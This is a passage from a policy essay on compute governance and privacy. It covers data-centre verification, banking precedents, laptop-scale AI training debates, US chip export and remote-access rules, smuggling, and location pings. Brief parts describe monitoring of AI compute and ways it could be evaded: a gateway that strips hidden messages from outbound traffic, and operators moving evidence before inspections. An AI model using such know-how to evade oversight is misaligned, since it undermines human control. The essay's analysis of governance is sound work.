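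Inspectors could also avoid text altogether. During training, chips send each other large updates to the model, whereas chips doing inference exchange much less. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* considers removing the fast connections between chips, or limiting them to 100 kilobits per second, and judges that governments could do either securely with a year's preparation. At that speed, sending one full update for a model with a trillion parameters, at one byte each, would take two and a half years. The same connection could carry about 2,000 words of plain text per second, though video needs far more bandwidth. Newer training methods compress their updates and send them less often, so it is hard to say how much a limit would slow a determined cheat. But this is clearly the best option for privacy, because it works without anyone recording what users say.

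None of this is a working system yet. Replay requires a model to give exactly the same output twice, which AI software often fails to do because of tiny rounding differences. The AI companies DeepSeek and Thinking Machines have largely solved that problem for their own training runs, and Thinking Machines reports a slowdown of only 5%. Another idea is to wipe the chips' memory regularly so that no half-trained model can remain there. In a first test by the engineering company Amodo Design, wiping one rack of chips took about a day and seems to have left more than 100 terabytes untouched. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026) proposes a gateway device that would record a data centre's traffic and remove hidden messages from what leaves it, but the design is only schematic. Rodriguez and Cox's summary of Plan A lists privacy-preserving auditing tools as still to be built.

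*Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) gives a fairly optimistic estimate that governments could verify compliance with rules on data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. They would have to install special hardware and build a data centre that both sides trusted to run private computations. IFP, an American think tank, recommends that government and industry build a fully verifiable data centre together.

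The information governments can verify soonest is also the least revealing. The UN's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) includes the amount of compute, its location, and its division between training and inference in what can be verified now or in the near future. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) discusses reports from chips that could later cover training data, training techniques and individual deployments of a model. Inspectors would learn more about the company from each addition, and perhaps something about its customers from the reports on deployments.

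The weak point of the hash-based design is that the check run on the isolated computer can be changed. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* describes the system as a versatile platform for many kinds of check. An inspector who is allowed to check whether a record came from inference could, with new software and the operator's cooperation, check whether the conversation was about explosives or the opposition party. Cryptography can hide what the two governments have agreed to keep hidden, but it can't stop them from agreeing to look at more. IFP also recommends that intelligence agencies develop their own ways of monitoring compute, and those agencies would presumably not limit themselves to a format agreed with China.

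A government could probably enforce rules on large data centres without reading people's conversations, at least once the necessary hardware exists. Critics of Plan A doubt that a government would choose to enforce them that way.

### What happened with banks

Something similar happened in banking. Under the American Bank Secrecy Act of 1970, Treasury rules of 1972 required banks to report cash transactions above $10,000. That threshold stayed the same for more than fifty years. In today's money it would be over $75,000, so inflation alone brought many more people under the rule. FinCEN, the Treasury's financial-crime office, received about 20.8 million of these reports in its 2023 fiscal year.

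Banks must also report transactions they find suspicious, and the law forbids them to tell the customer. FinCEN gets roughly 4 million of these suspicious activity reports a year and reads almost none of them, according to the Complex Systems podcast episode *Cheap cognition and the end of practical obscurity, with Garrison Lovely*. Agents of ICE, the American immigration enforcement agency, search the database of these reports about a million times a year.

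Alexander uses banks to argue that chip rules are ordinary. His bank knows who sold him a $9.99 sandwich, he writes, and would alert the government if the seller were Iranian. He thinks making chipmakers identify their customers hardly matters by comparison. He is right about the sale of chips, where the customers are mostly large companies and sellers don't learn about individuals' everyday purchases. He also fairly objects to critics who accept bank monitoring but call chip rules dystopian.

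But the comparison shows only that people put up with bank monitoring, which is intrusive on most of the five measures. It affects almost everyone with a bank account. Payments reveal where people go and what they buy. The government gets its own copy of the reports, and customers can't contest a report they never hear about. The burden is usually light only on the third measure, what a rule prevents people from doing.

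Critics can read the same history as a warning about fixed thresholds, and the problem would be worse for chips because compute gets about 30% cheaper every year. At that rate, a threshold fixed in FLOP would lose seven-eighths of its dollar value in about six years, roughly as much as the $10,000 threshold lost in fifty. The training run of 10²⁶ operations that once cost $100 million would cost less than $3 million after a decade, which many start-ups could afford. A government could raise the threshold as prices fell, but Congress didn't do that for banks in half a century. The ICE searches suggest a second warning, that once a government has a database, agencies with other purposes will want to use it.

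However, bank history doesn't show that rules on chips will lead to monitoring people, as the critics' reading requires. Bank reports covered individuals from the start because many customers were individuals. A rule on chips would reach chatbot users only if the government added a duty to store or report what they type. American thresholds for AI haven't proved permanent either, since the 2023 order that set the 10²⁶ figure was revoked long before falling prices could make it matter. The banking precedent is therefore weak evidence against registering chips and data centres, but much stronger evidence against letting anyone store conversations.

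AI strengthens this case further by making old records easier to search. When almost nobody has time to read the reports, most of the people in them have some protection. The Complex Systems episode describes how cheap AI removes that protection. No police force could read billions of stored chatbot conversations, but a language model could search all of them for a name or an opinion.

### Power over everyone who depends on AI

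Whoever controls chips can also have power over people without learning anything about them. CFG's *Advanced AI Possible Futures* warns that as AI becomes crucial to the economy, power may concentrate among those who control its supply, such as chip suppliers and the owners of data centres. That could happen without any regulation. Frederike's *Europe 2031 is a bet not a forecast* discusses a scenario in which Europe's own models are too far behind to rely on and Washington and Beijing have banned open models. Europeans then depend on foreign models and computing power, and can lose access to both.

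Chip rules could create an off switch for the AI that people depend on, and its design matters a lot. The blogger Zvi's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* quotes a comment by Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, that distinguishes between kinds of "pause button". Some would let a few powerful actors cut off people they disliked while exempting themselves. Plan A's version would let a handful of actors shut down AI computing only for everybody at once, which Buterin considers a big improvement. A government couldn't easily use such a switch to silence one newspaper or one opposition party. But a shutdown would hit everyone who relied on AI, including people in countries that had no say in the decision.

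The LessWrong critic worries that a government might use the switch for reasons unrelated to dangerous AI. If China's economy depended less on AI chips than America's, for example, China could gain by destroying both countries' chips. Nuclear deterrence works partly because radar can show whether missiles are in the air, but the only warning of dangerous AI might come from a panel of experts who usually disagree.

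Plan A also says little about how governments would settle smaller disputes. In its scenario for 2031, a Chinese company makes progress on AI that keeps learning while it works. American regulators want to ban this, Chinese regulators don't, and the two presidents bargain and threaten until they agree on a ban. The company would have no obvious way to appeal, so this process does badly on the fifth measure, recourse. The Plan A author replied that the project had debated how much structure to impose and would gladly adopt a better structure. Rules fixed in advance are one possibility. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) distinguishes agreements based on a set of rules from enforcement at a government's discretion. If the rules were published, people would at least know what they may do.

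The technologist Ramez Naam, whom Zvi also quotes, objects more broadly that Plan A's proposals violate at least the spirit of the First and Fourth Amendments to the US Constitution, which protect free speech and forbid unreasonable searches. He accepts that the intent is anti-authoritarian but calls the proposals "profoundly authoritarian". Zvi answers that Naam compares Plan A with a world in which AI advances at full speed and nothing goes badly wrong, but offers no plan for getting there.

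Buterin thinks the two camps mostly disagree about how soon superintelligence will arrive. He would side with the detractors if he were confident that AI would remain a normal technology, and would be closer to Plan A if he expected superintelligence by 2030. That seems to explain why people support or oppose the plan. But a tap on a data centre reveals the same conversations whenever superintelligence arrives, so the date affects only whether the intrusion is worth accepting.

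Alexander's main answer on power is that Plan A would spread it. Companies would have to publish their research, so rivals with enough chips could catch up. The AI Futures Project predicts that by 2035 about ten companies, in three to six countries, would each have at least a quarter as much compute as the leader. Users could then switch providers if one government abused its access. Alexander is less confident than the project that this would work. He admits that a less idealistic government could ban open-weight models and drop the requirement to publish research.

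## The case that the advantage is temporary, and the reply that it can be preserved

The comparison so far is based on the assumption that training a general AI system requires a data centre. Some supporters of strict limits on chips expect that a good home computer will one day be enough. They disagree about whether society can avoid this, and about how much freedom people would have to give up to avoid it.

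### Superintelligence on a laptop

In 2026 Adam Scholl, who writes about AI risk, argued on LessWrong that it is probably possible in principle to train superintelligence (AI that far exceeds human ability at nearly everything) on a laptop. He worried that people who discuss halting AI often leave this out. Scholl thinks it is lucky that today's training methods are "absurdly inefficient", because fairly light controls might therefore slow AI a lot. By light he means about as burdensome as the work of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. Examples include a ban on AI data centres or on powerful graphics processors.

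Scholl thinks humanity would be foolish to pass up such bans, which place a light burden on people and would temporarily gain time for research on making superintelligence safe. But he expects somebody to build it eventually unless governments adopt drastically more burdensome or invasive controls. According to a later comment in the thread, holding off superintelligence for centuries, rather than years or a few decades, might require somebody to screen enough of the computations on each laptop and enough of the thoughts in each brain.

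One participant argued that anyone who is confident that data centres will be enough for advanced AI needs a very detailed theory of intelligence to be confident that laptops won't be. This seems hasty, because the same participant estimated that a future cluster would be about 100 million times faster than a future laptop. At that ratio, a laptop would need more than 270,000 years to do what the cluster does in a day. Better algorithms would have to make up nearly all of that difference for a laptop to be enough.

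A more sceptical participant compared the idea to growing a bacterium with some special property in a garage, which may be possible, but only for someone who already has a suitable strain. Human brains learn efficiently partly because evolution did much of the optimisation in advance, so a laptop might manage only the last few weeks or months of training, starting from components that somebody else had trained. If that is right, a rule against publishing powerful models, like the one in Plan A, would keep most people from getting those components, and cheap laptops would matter much less.

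### Byrnes's case for modest compute

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies how the brain learns, has more specific reasons to expect that a home computer will be enough. He doesn't think large language models, the technology behind chatbots, will ever become superintelligent. He expects somebody to discover a different learning algorithm, similar to the one in the human cortex, the brain's outer layer. He takes human intelligence as evidence that such an algorithm exists. The design of the whole brain has to fit into a rather small genome, and people used brains of that same design to invent farming, science and rockets, even though the design evolved on the African savannah, where none of these were of any use. Byrnes concludes that the core of intelligence is probably fairly simple, even though decades of neuroscience haven't found it.

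Byrnes's *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023) treats the brain's own computation as an upper limit on what such an algorithm would need. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means AI that could do science as well as the mathematician John von Neumann.) A computer should need much less than a full simulation of the brain would take. In Byrnes's comparison, a laptop can multiply numbers directly, or it can simulate every transistor in a pocket calculator that is multiplying them, which takes vastly longer. Similarly, a programmer trying to reproduce the Super Nintendo perfectly, a games console from 1990, struggled to make his software keep up on a PC whose clock ran 1,000 times faster than the console's. Rougher imitations had played the same games well on PCs of the 1990s.

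On this basis Byrnes gave a 75% chance that one high-end gaming PC from January 2023 could run a human-level AI at human speed. That estimate does not cover training. Raising a newborn into a competent 20-year-old engineer takes about 20 times as much brain activity as one year of that engineer's work. Byrnes cites an estimate that the same ratio might be several hundred million for language models, and says he has no great explanation for the difference. If brain-like AI followed the human ratio, the kind of computer that could run it could also train it from scratch. Byrnes now expects one gaming graphics card to be enough for both.

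A PC that could only just run such an AI at human speed would still take 20 years to give it a 20-year education. Byrnes expects training to take a couple of weeks, which would require either a much more efficient program or roughly 500 such PCs working in parallel. Jacob Cannell, who commented on a draft, thought training would need about 1,000 graphics processors to provide enough memory. A start-up or a university could obtain a cluster of that size, but most individuals could not. Even a modest error in Byrnes's estimate could therefore change whether a rule on training has to cover private homes.

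If Byrnes is right, most compute governance would stop working. *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* concludes that human-level AI would be "abundant and ungovernable" without extraordinary measures such as totalitarian surveillance. Byrnes has since estimated that tens of thousands of actors around the world could train superintelligence. He thinks it is only slightly useful for governments to know where all the giant data centres are and what code runs in them.

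Byrnes is no more hopeful about governing knowledge. He thinks the discovery will come from researchers who play with toy models and publish the results on public websites. He thinks governments are so unlikely to regulate this work that discussing it is a waste of time. Researchers in this field can welcome campaigns to pause AI, because most of those campaigns are about language models, which these researchers also dislike.

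One of Byrnes's warnings doesn't depend on his theory of the brain. Even if training stays so expensive that only a few closely watched companies can do it, he expects the finished models to eventually appear on the dark web, where a great many people could afford to modify them.

### How the advantage could shrink, disappear or reverse

People who call the advantage of governing chips temporary may mean any of three things, and each needs different assumptions.

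| The advantage of governing chips | What would have to be true |
|---|---|
| shrinks | A given level of AI capability keeps getting cheaper to reach, and the government has to prevent that level, not just the most advanced AI of the day |
| disappears | Commodity hardware is enough to train AI of that level, and the method is public |
| reverses | Commodity hardware is enough, but few people know the method or could use it, and the government has no unobtrusive way to restrict home computers |

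Falling compute prices alone wouldn't shrink the advantage. A government concerned only with the world's most powerful AI could raise its threshold every year, and the rule would still apply to a few giant companies. One argument for doing so is that bigger systems will always be smarter than smaller ones, so responsible organisations with large clusters could protect everyone from careless people with small ones. Byrnes doubts that they would. An AI that can engineer a pandemic remains dangerous even if a smarter one exists elsewhere, and capable institutions often fail to prevent risks they understand. His example is gain-of-function research, which makes pathogens more dangerous in order to study them and which governments have not banned. If he is right, the government has to keep its threshold at a fixed level of danger, which more people can afford to reach each year.

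The advantage disappears when the threshold falls to hardware that individuals own and anyone can look up how to use it. Premise 5 of the argument for chips then fails, because controlling hardware would mean controlling home computers, which would affect almost everyone, as would controlling what people may read. Scholl's argument supports this claim, since the screening his thread describes would have to cover both laptops and thoughts, but it doesn't show that either route would be worse.

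The advantage would reverse only if hardware became common while the ability to use it stayed rare. Byrnes's figures make this conceivable. If tens of thousands of actors could train superintelligence, rules about those people would affect far fewer individuals than rules about every gaming PC. (By the start of 2023, people had already bought about 130,000 of Nvidia's RTX 4090, then a new model.) But the reversal might not last. Once somebody published the method, the authorities would have to look for it among everyone who could read it. Chip rules might also remain less intrusive if manufacturers could build restrictions into chips without anyone monitoring their owners.

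The advantage will quite plausibly shrink, but it would disappear only after a scientific discovery that nobody has made. For it to reverse, there would also have to be a period in which few people could use that discovery.

### Habryka's reply

Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, answered Scholl in the same thread. He accepts that society would have to take drastic and invasive measures if people could already train superintelligence on an ordinary laptop. But he argues that society can avoid reaching that point, because computers and algorithms improve through people's work, and people can stop doing that work. With such restraint, he thinks it could be more than 100 years before a laptop is enough.

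On the hardware side, Habryka would end the steady improvement in transistors if it threatened to leave a surveillance state as the only alternative. Gwern argued in *Slowing Moore's Law* that regulators could slow progress in computing by controlling chip factories, because advanced factories are expensive and vulnerable to governments. Such a rule would intrude little by most measures. Consumers would give up faster computers, but nobody would need to know how they used the ones they had.

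Algorithms can't be controlled at factories as chips can, so Habryka's approach to them relies first on limiting investment. He guesses, with about 85% confidence, that curbing large industrial investment in AI would be enough and that governments wouldn't have to restrict independent research. He doesn't think independent researchers would soon build the kind of AI the curbs are meant to prevent, because at some point in the coming decades the work would need industrial-scale investment.

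There is some quantitative support for this. Habryka estimates that about half of all progress in algorithms depends on the growth of hardware, so that AI would advance at about a quarter of its present speed if companies stopped adding chips. In early 2026 a member of the AI Futures Project checked that guess against the group's forecasting model. The model assumes that ten times more compute for experiments makes research about 2.5 times as productive, which gives

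yearly gain in research effort from compute = 2.5^(log₁₀ *g*)

where *g* is the factor by which compute for experiments grows in a year. With *g* between 2 and 3, compute multiplies research effort by about 1.3 to 1.55 a year. Growth in the number of researchers and programmers multiplies it by only about 1.1 to 1.2. Compute therefore accounts for roughly 70% of the growth in research effort.

In the model, stopping compute growth at the start of 2027 delays AI that can fully automate coding from 2030 to 2039, a slowdown of about four times. Stopping it two years later causes a delay of only about a year. For home computers, however, progress in algorithms matters more than progress in AI as a whole, and in the model algorithmic progress slows by only about half on average over the first 12 years. Limits on data centres would therefore also prolong the period in which such limits work, but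 not indefinitely.

Some participants feared that researchers who couldn't get more chips would put more effort into algorithms. One answer was that they probably would, but would still achieve less than they do now, because they use large amounts of compute to get results faster. That is plausible for the current approach to AI, but less so for an approach that never needed many chips.

Nick Tarleton, another participant, points out that training on a single PC might become possible only after expensive experiments have shown how to do it, or might become possible without them. By Tarleton's account, Habryka assumes the experiments are necessary and Scholl predicts they aren't. Limits on large clusters would delay the discovery in the first case and might barely affect it in the second. Tarleton gives more weight than Habryka does to the possibility that somebody will find a much more efficient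 kind of AI through theory alone. Byrnes's researchers with their toy models wouldn't need industrial investment either. The 85% is therefore mostly a judgement about how discoveries in AI happen, and the evidence for it comes from language models, which improved while companies spent more and more on chips.

Habryka calls a sudden breakthrough in training efficiency the big "if" in his argument. He says it might be worth giving up substantial civil liberties to guard against one, though he would consider that only after governments had taken the basic precautions against gradual progress.

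### Stigma

Habryka relies on public disapproval as much as on law. A world that had agreed to something like the IAEA for AI would probably already regard building superintelligence as disgraceful, which would keep talented people and investors away from it, so less enforcement would be needed. He admits that the stigma or the regulation could collapse at any time, as nuclear agreements could, and that superintelligence would then be closer than before because other sciences would have advanced. But this would be a political failure, and it wouldn't show that only an Orwellian state could have succeeded.

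Nuclear weapons may be too easy a comparison, because very few people want to design better bombs in their spare time, whereas many would probably keep working on AI algorithms after a ban on institutional research. Stopping them would take more restrictions on speech. Habryka replies that much of this difference results from the stigma against nuclear weapons. Another participant points out that people must be unusually deluded or evil to want to start a pandemic, but ordinary errors could lead someone to think superintelligence is a great thing to build. A more efficient algorithm also has many harmless and profitable uses, so it would be hard to make people ashamed of inventing one.

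Stigma can be hard on individuals even though it needs no police. One supporter of a treaty against superintelligence said that if a professor does cutting-edge work on general AI, students should avoid the professor's classes and protest, colleagues should shun the professor, the university should press the professor to change fields, and the government should then cut the funding. This could end a career, so it is intrusive on the third measure, what a rule prevents people from doing. It is even worse on the fifth, recourse, because nobody can appeal against being shunned.

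### What happened with laser enrichment

Habryka credits the IAEA with heavily curtailing research into cheaper ways to build nuclear weapons, and he thinks governments could treat AI algorithms in much the same way. Another participant in the thread answered that the most relevant nuclear research was never banned. Uranium for a bomb has to be enriched, which means increasing its share of the isotope uranium-235. Countries usually do this with large numbers of centrifuges, which inspectors have a fair chance of finding. Since the 1970s, scientists have also explored enriching uranium with lasers. A cheap laser method that worked in a basement with ordinary parts would be much harder for inspectors to find.

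According to this participant, anyone may do basic research that could lead to a way of enriching uranium. Officials would visit a person who was building a system to enrich it by the kilogram, but academics invent new lasers and new ways of separating isotopes all the time, and publish them without anyone asking questions. In the 1980s, the participant's PhD adviser wrote a book with a chapter on separating isotopes by laser, which suggested future research but didn't mention that the results might be dangerous.

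Published sources mostly support this. The American Physical Society's *The Benefits and Risks of Laser Isotope Separation* openly explains the principle: isotopes absorb slightly different wavelengths of light, so a precisely tuned laser can excite one and leave the others alone. In another article, the society warned that a method called SILEX could be used to make nuclear weapons material in secret.

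SILEX is also the main exception to the participant's account. Australian scientists developed it in 1992 without American government involvement, and the United States classified it anyway. The Federation of American Scientists' *A Glimpse of the SILEX Uranium Enrichment Process* calls this the rarest of cases, since the American government can normally classify only information that it owns or controls. The Atomic Energy Act makes an exception for information about nuclear weapons and related matters. So the law left early laser research alone but allowed the state to take control of a private invention once it was close to working.

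So far no cheap method has appeared. The American government's attempt to enrich uranium with lasers ended in 1999, mainly because the lasers were too expensive and complicated. SILEX is further along. Global Laser Enrichment finished a large demonstration in 2025 and hopes to use the method commercially by 2030, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *The Double-Edged Sword of Laser Enrichment*. But its planned plant in Kentucky will cost billions of dollars. This gives Habryka some support, because after half a century of mostly open research, the last stage still takes industrial investment, and a government can easily find a plant of that size.

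It may just be luck, though, that nobody has found a way to enrich uranium in a basement. The participant who raised the example knew of no proof that it is impossible. Even if someone managed it, governments could still try to control the supply of raw uranium. AI has no such fallback, because compute is its closest equivalent to uranium, and in the scenario that worries Scholl, everybody already has enough compute.

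### Controls on knowledge to keep controls on chips light

Habryka agreed that the description of nuclear research was roughly what he had in mind. The authorities would leave computer scientists doing related work alone, but they would turn up at the door of researchers who tried to publish a new technique that made training twice as efficient. He thinks this would prevent most large investment in such research, at least within one country, but is less sure what would happen internationally.

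This is a control on knowledge of the kind governing chips was supposed to make unnecessary. It would directly affect far fewer people than a rule on home computers, and it wouldn't require anyone to read private conversations, because a paper is public by nature. But its authors would lose the freedom to publish a scientific result, and the police might visit them if they published it anyway. If the state also classified the result, as it did with SILEX, they might find it hard to challenge the decision publicly. The rule could also affect people with no interest in superintelligence, since a technique that halves the cost of training a chatbot might do the same for software that analyzes X-rays.

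The rule would be much more intrusive if it had to stop ideas from spreading privately. *Hardware is Centralized, Software is Decentralized* argues that restricting software or publication would take a great deal of surveillance and control of engineers and researchers. That is a fair criticism of any rule meant to catch every exchange between two researchers, but Habryka's version only needs to make efficiency research unattractive to companies and investors. It can work despite some leaks, as long as independent researchers can't complete the research by themselves. That condition will be harder to meet if AI tools let one person do the work of a large research team.

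Keeping chip rules light for decades would probably require some restrictions on research, and these should count as part of the intrusion of governing chips. But a government that left chips alone and relied on controlling knowledge would need much stricter restrictions, because companies could test every new idea on ever larger clusters. If the AI Futures Project's model is roughly right, stopping the growth of compute would halve the speed at which algorithms improve, without censoring anybody. Chip rules combined with a narrow publication rule would therefore still intrude less than knowledge controls alone, at least while progress depends on large experiments. If theory alone is enough for progress, a government would also have to restrict small-scale research and private discussion, and chip rules would do little to reduce the need for those restrictions.

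Restricting publication could also make it harder to tell which of these situations the world is in. One participant suspected that it would barely slow fundamental research and would mainly hold back the visible final products. Specialists might still notice someone nearing a much more efficient algorithm, but governments and the public would see fewer alarming demonstrations before an ordinary computer was enough.

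## Whom existing chip rules touch

The United States already regulates AI chips through export controls. As written, the rules on selling chips mostly burden companies and leave citizens alone. Rules on renting chips come closer to affecting individuals, and smuggling gives governments a reason to track chips long after the first sale.

### The January 2026 export rule

In *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, Alexander lists five duties that the Trump administration "quietly enacted" for AI chipmakers in January 2026, including customer identification, physical security and laboratory tests. The list is roughly right, but the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) applies only to exporters who want to ship certain chips from the United States to China or Macau. A company that sells the same chips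 in Texas or France has no duties under this rule. The bureau, the Commerce Department's export-control office, used to refuse licences for sales to China and Macau by default. Since 15 January 2026 it has considered applications case by case if the exporter meets its conditions.

The rule covers Nvidia's H200 and chips of similar or lower performance. An exporter who wants a licence has to:

- show that the sale won't delay American orders, and that China and Macau will receive no more than half as much of that chip's computing power as American customers have;
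- describe how the buyer screens its own customers and keeps the chips physically secure;
- list any remote users who will rent the chips from China, Russia, Iran or five other places, or whose parent company is based there;
- have an independent American laboratory test a sample from every shipment.

The rule's requirements fall on a handful of companies. The bureau expects 100 more licence applications a year and 28.3 extra hours of paperwork for the entire industry. That looks too low even by its own figures, since 100 applications at 29.7 minutes each would take nearly 50 hours. The estimate also can't include the work of investigating a buyer's customers. But company lawyers will do that work too, so it doesn't increase the number of individuals the rule affects.

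The list of remote users is the first place where individuals could appear. It must include users located in the named countries as well as companies based there, and the wording makes no exception for a private person who rents a few chips by the hour. The exporter collects these names from the buyer and gives them to the American government.

Another condition, which Alexander doesn't mention, could reach much further. Suppose a Chinese cloud company buys H200s and rents some of them to a start-up, which trains a chatbot. The exporter has to verify that neither company will give military or intelligence users remote access to "any algorithm trained on" the chips. American export law counts the national police as military users. Read literally, the condition means the start-up has to keep Chinese soldiers and police officers from using its chatbot, which it can hardly do without finding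 out who its users are. The rule doesn't specify how it should do this. The bureau may check the exporter's statements "using any methods it deems appropriate".

In practice, a start-up might only add a line to its terms of service, and the bureau might accept that. But the text of this existing chip rule covers people who talk to a chatbot as well as the sale of the chip. Those users live in China, so American citizens have little reason to notice, but the users still count as individuals when judging how intrusive chip rules are.

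They would also have very little recourse. The rule gives a remote user no way to see or correct an entry in the list, and the US Privacy Act protects only citizens and permanent residents. The law behind the rule exempts export controls from the usual requirement to consult the public first and from most ordinary court review.

### Identifying people who rent chips

A more intrusive American proposal never took effect. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed that American cloud companies verify the identity of all their foreign customers. For each account, the company would have recorded a name, an address, an email address, a telephone number, the means of payment and the IP addresses the customer connected from. The identity checks would have applied to anyone who rented processing, storage or networking, even on a free trial, no matter how little computing power they used. A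 company would have had to keep these records even on a student in Lyon who rented a cheap server for a personal website. Americans would have noticed the checks too, because a company can't tell which customers are foreign without asking all of them.

AI was only part of the reason. Foreign hackers rent American servers to disguise where their attacks come from, and a small server is enough for this, which explains why there was no threshold. A second duty, which did concern AI, would have required companies to report foreign customers who trained large models capable of helping with cyber-attacks.

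The Biden administration did not finalize the proposal before leaving office. In January 2025 Trump revoked the executive order that provided the legal basis for the duty to report AI training. The duty to identify customers rested on an older order, which Trump had signed in January 2021, so the government could revive it without a new AI policy.

The Trump administration has since regulated rented chips differently. Chinese companies that can't buy the best American chips can use them over the internet in countries such as Malaysia and Singapore. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since 19 November, requires a licence for chips in any data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under an American arms embargo. Data centres, chip exporters and foreign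 chip factories must investigate their customers. Systems that recommend products or videos are exempt. Most exports of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need a licence too, unless the customer is an American company.

"Significant" has a number. The law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) that the rule applies above 12 million units of total processing performance, or TPP, the measure that American export law uses for chips:

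TPP = trillions of operations per second × number of bits in each operand

An H100 performs about 990 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is roughly 15,800, and about 760 of them reach the limit. At $40,000 each, they cost about $30 million. That is still very little hardware by the standards of frontier AI, since 760 H100s would need more than four years, even at full speed, to perform 10²⁶ operations. Spreading the work over several sites doesn't avoid the limit, because the rule adds up the computing power of linked data centres.

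The limit does not affect the student in Lyon, and it would not affect a student in Shanghai, because only companies trigger it. Some individuals will still appear in the records. A data centre has to find out whether people in the listed countries directly or indirectly own or control a customer, so its files will probably name shareholders. It may also have to look into small accounts that seem to belong together. The 2024 proposal also concerned rented computing, but it would have required much more information. The two differ mainly in their thresholds.

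### How smuggling leads to tracking

On 3 December 2026 Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, told the Senate Banking Committee that he believed people were smuggling computers containing Nvidia's chips into China. He had never acknowledged this before, according to NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026). He maintained that Nvidia had complied with the export controls (Mollman, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*, 2026). He wrote in his *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026) that he didn't believe Nvidia had sold restricted chips to any customer it thought would divert them to China.

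If he is right, checks at the point of sale may not stop smuggling. A careful seller can question the buyer and find nothing wrong, and the chips can still end up in China. In December 2025, for example, the US Justice Department announced that a Texas businessman and his company had pleaded guilty in a scheme to illegally export at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s. Prosecutors said that others in the network had replaced Nvidia's labels with those of a fictitious company. Nvidia's sales records alone would not have shown where those chips went.

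FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that supports tracking chips, cites a Financial Times report that smugglers moved more than $1 billion of Nvidia's AI chips into China in three months of 2025. At $40,000 a chip, that would be about 25,000 chips. It also cites a Reuters report that the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its latest model on smuggled Blackwell chips, which are a generation newer than the H200. Epoch AI's median estimate of smuggling implies an even larger trade.

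So compute is less excludable than the four-property case for governing chips assumes, which affects how intrusive chip governance is as well as how feasible it is. If chips stayed with their first buyer, a government would need only a list of buyers. Because they don't, it wants to know who resells them, then where each chip is, and finally who is using it, with each step bringing the records closer to somebody's daily work.

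The last step doesn't follow from smuggling alone. According to *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026), Senator Tim Scott, who chairs the committee, complained in his opening statement that American chips physically end up with Chinese companies, and that Chinese developers use chips in places like Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand over the internet. A location check can catch a chip that has moved to Shenzhen, but not a developer in Shenzhen who rents a chip in Malaysia, because that chip is where it should be. Only information about customers helps there, and some of those customers may be individuals.

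Chip tracking has already begun without a law requiring it. Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, reported that on 30 November Nvidia announced a requirement for neoclouds, cloud companies that specialise in renting out AI chips. Those outside the United States must use its free software, Fleet Intelligence, which uses technical data from servers and communication delays to assess whether chips are in their authorised location. According to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026), the software covers more than 100,000 data-centre chips, a small part of the millions that Nvidia has sold. Huang conceded in his statement that no company could stop smuggling alone, and offered to share information with the government.

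The fourth measure is who holds the records or the off switch. Fleet Intelligence gives Nvidia a good deal of information about its customers' machines, and a neocloud that objects can't easily switch to another supplier. But the technical data is about servers, and checking a server's location doesn't require the names of the people whose work runs on it.

### The Chip Security Act

Congress is considering making location checks compulsory. The Chip Security Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in May 2025, would require exported AI chips to have a mechanism that shows whether they have been diverted. The version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026, which Rehman (2026) quotes in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, would give the Commerce Department up to a year to impose the requirement. Commerce could choose among mechanisms such as "pings" or periodic inspections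 of the place where the chips are supposed to be.

A ping works like this. A trusted server sends the chip a message, the chip sends back a signed reply, and the server measures how long that took. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so

greatest possible distance = round-trip time in milliseconds × 200 km ÷ 2

If a chip answers a server in Singapore within 10 milliseconds, it is at most 1,000 kilometres away, so it is not in mainland China. A smuggler can delay the reply but can't make it travel faster than light. A slow reply doesn't prove that the chip is farther away, because a network fault could also cause the delay.

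This reveals very little about anyone. The server receives a machine's rough location, but nothing about what the machine is doing. Inspections would show more, but they would take place in data centres. Rehman thinks they would be too weak, because an operator who knows when the inspectors are coming can move the evidence. She wants random visits, as in nuclear inspections.

The records might be more personal than the ping. Licence holders would have to tell Commerce if they learned that a chip was in the wrong place or with the wrong user. The 2025 Senate bill would also let Commerce keep a record of each chip's location and current end user. That user is a company if the chip is in a data centre, but for a graphics card it could be whoever has it at home.

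High-end gaming cards seem to fall under the bill. The House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025) defines the covered products by their export codes, including 3A090, the code for advanced computing chips. The American controls of October 2022 left out gaming chips, but a year later the Federal Register's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) rewrote that code to include any chip with a total processing performance (TPP) of 4,800 or more, even if it was not designed or marketed for data centres. Nvidia's RTX 4090 gaming card performs about 330 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which gives it a TPP of roughly 5,300. Nvidia responded by making a slightly slower version for China, the RTX 4090 D. The newer RTX 5090 is also over the limit, but most gaming cards are well below it.

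The same code applies to the January and November rules, but neither is likely to affect gamers much. The January route requires a customer-screening plan and a physical security report, which makes it useless for consumer sales. The November rule's data-centre provision concerns hundreds of chips at a time. That rule's licence requirement for countries such as Brazil could affect buyers of the strongest cards, depending on which exceptions for consumer products apply.

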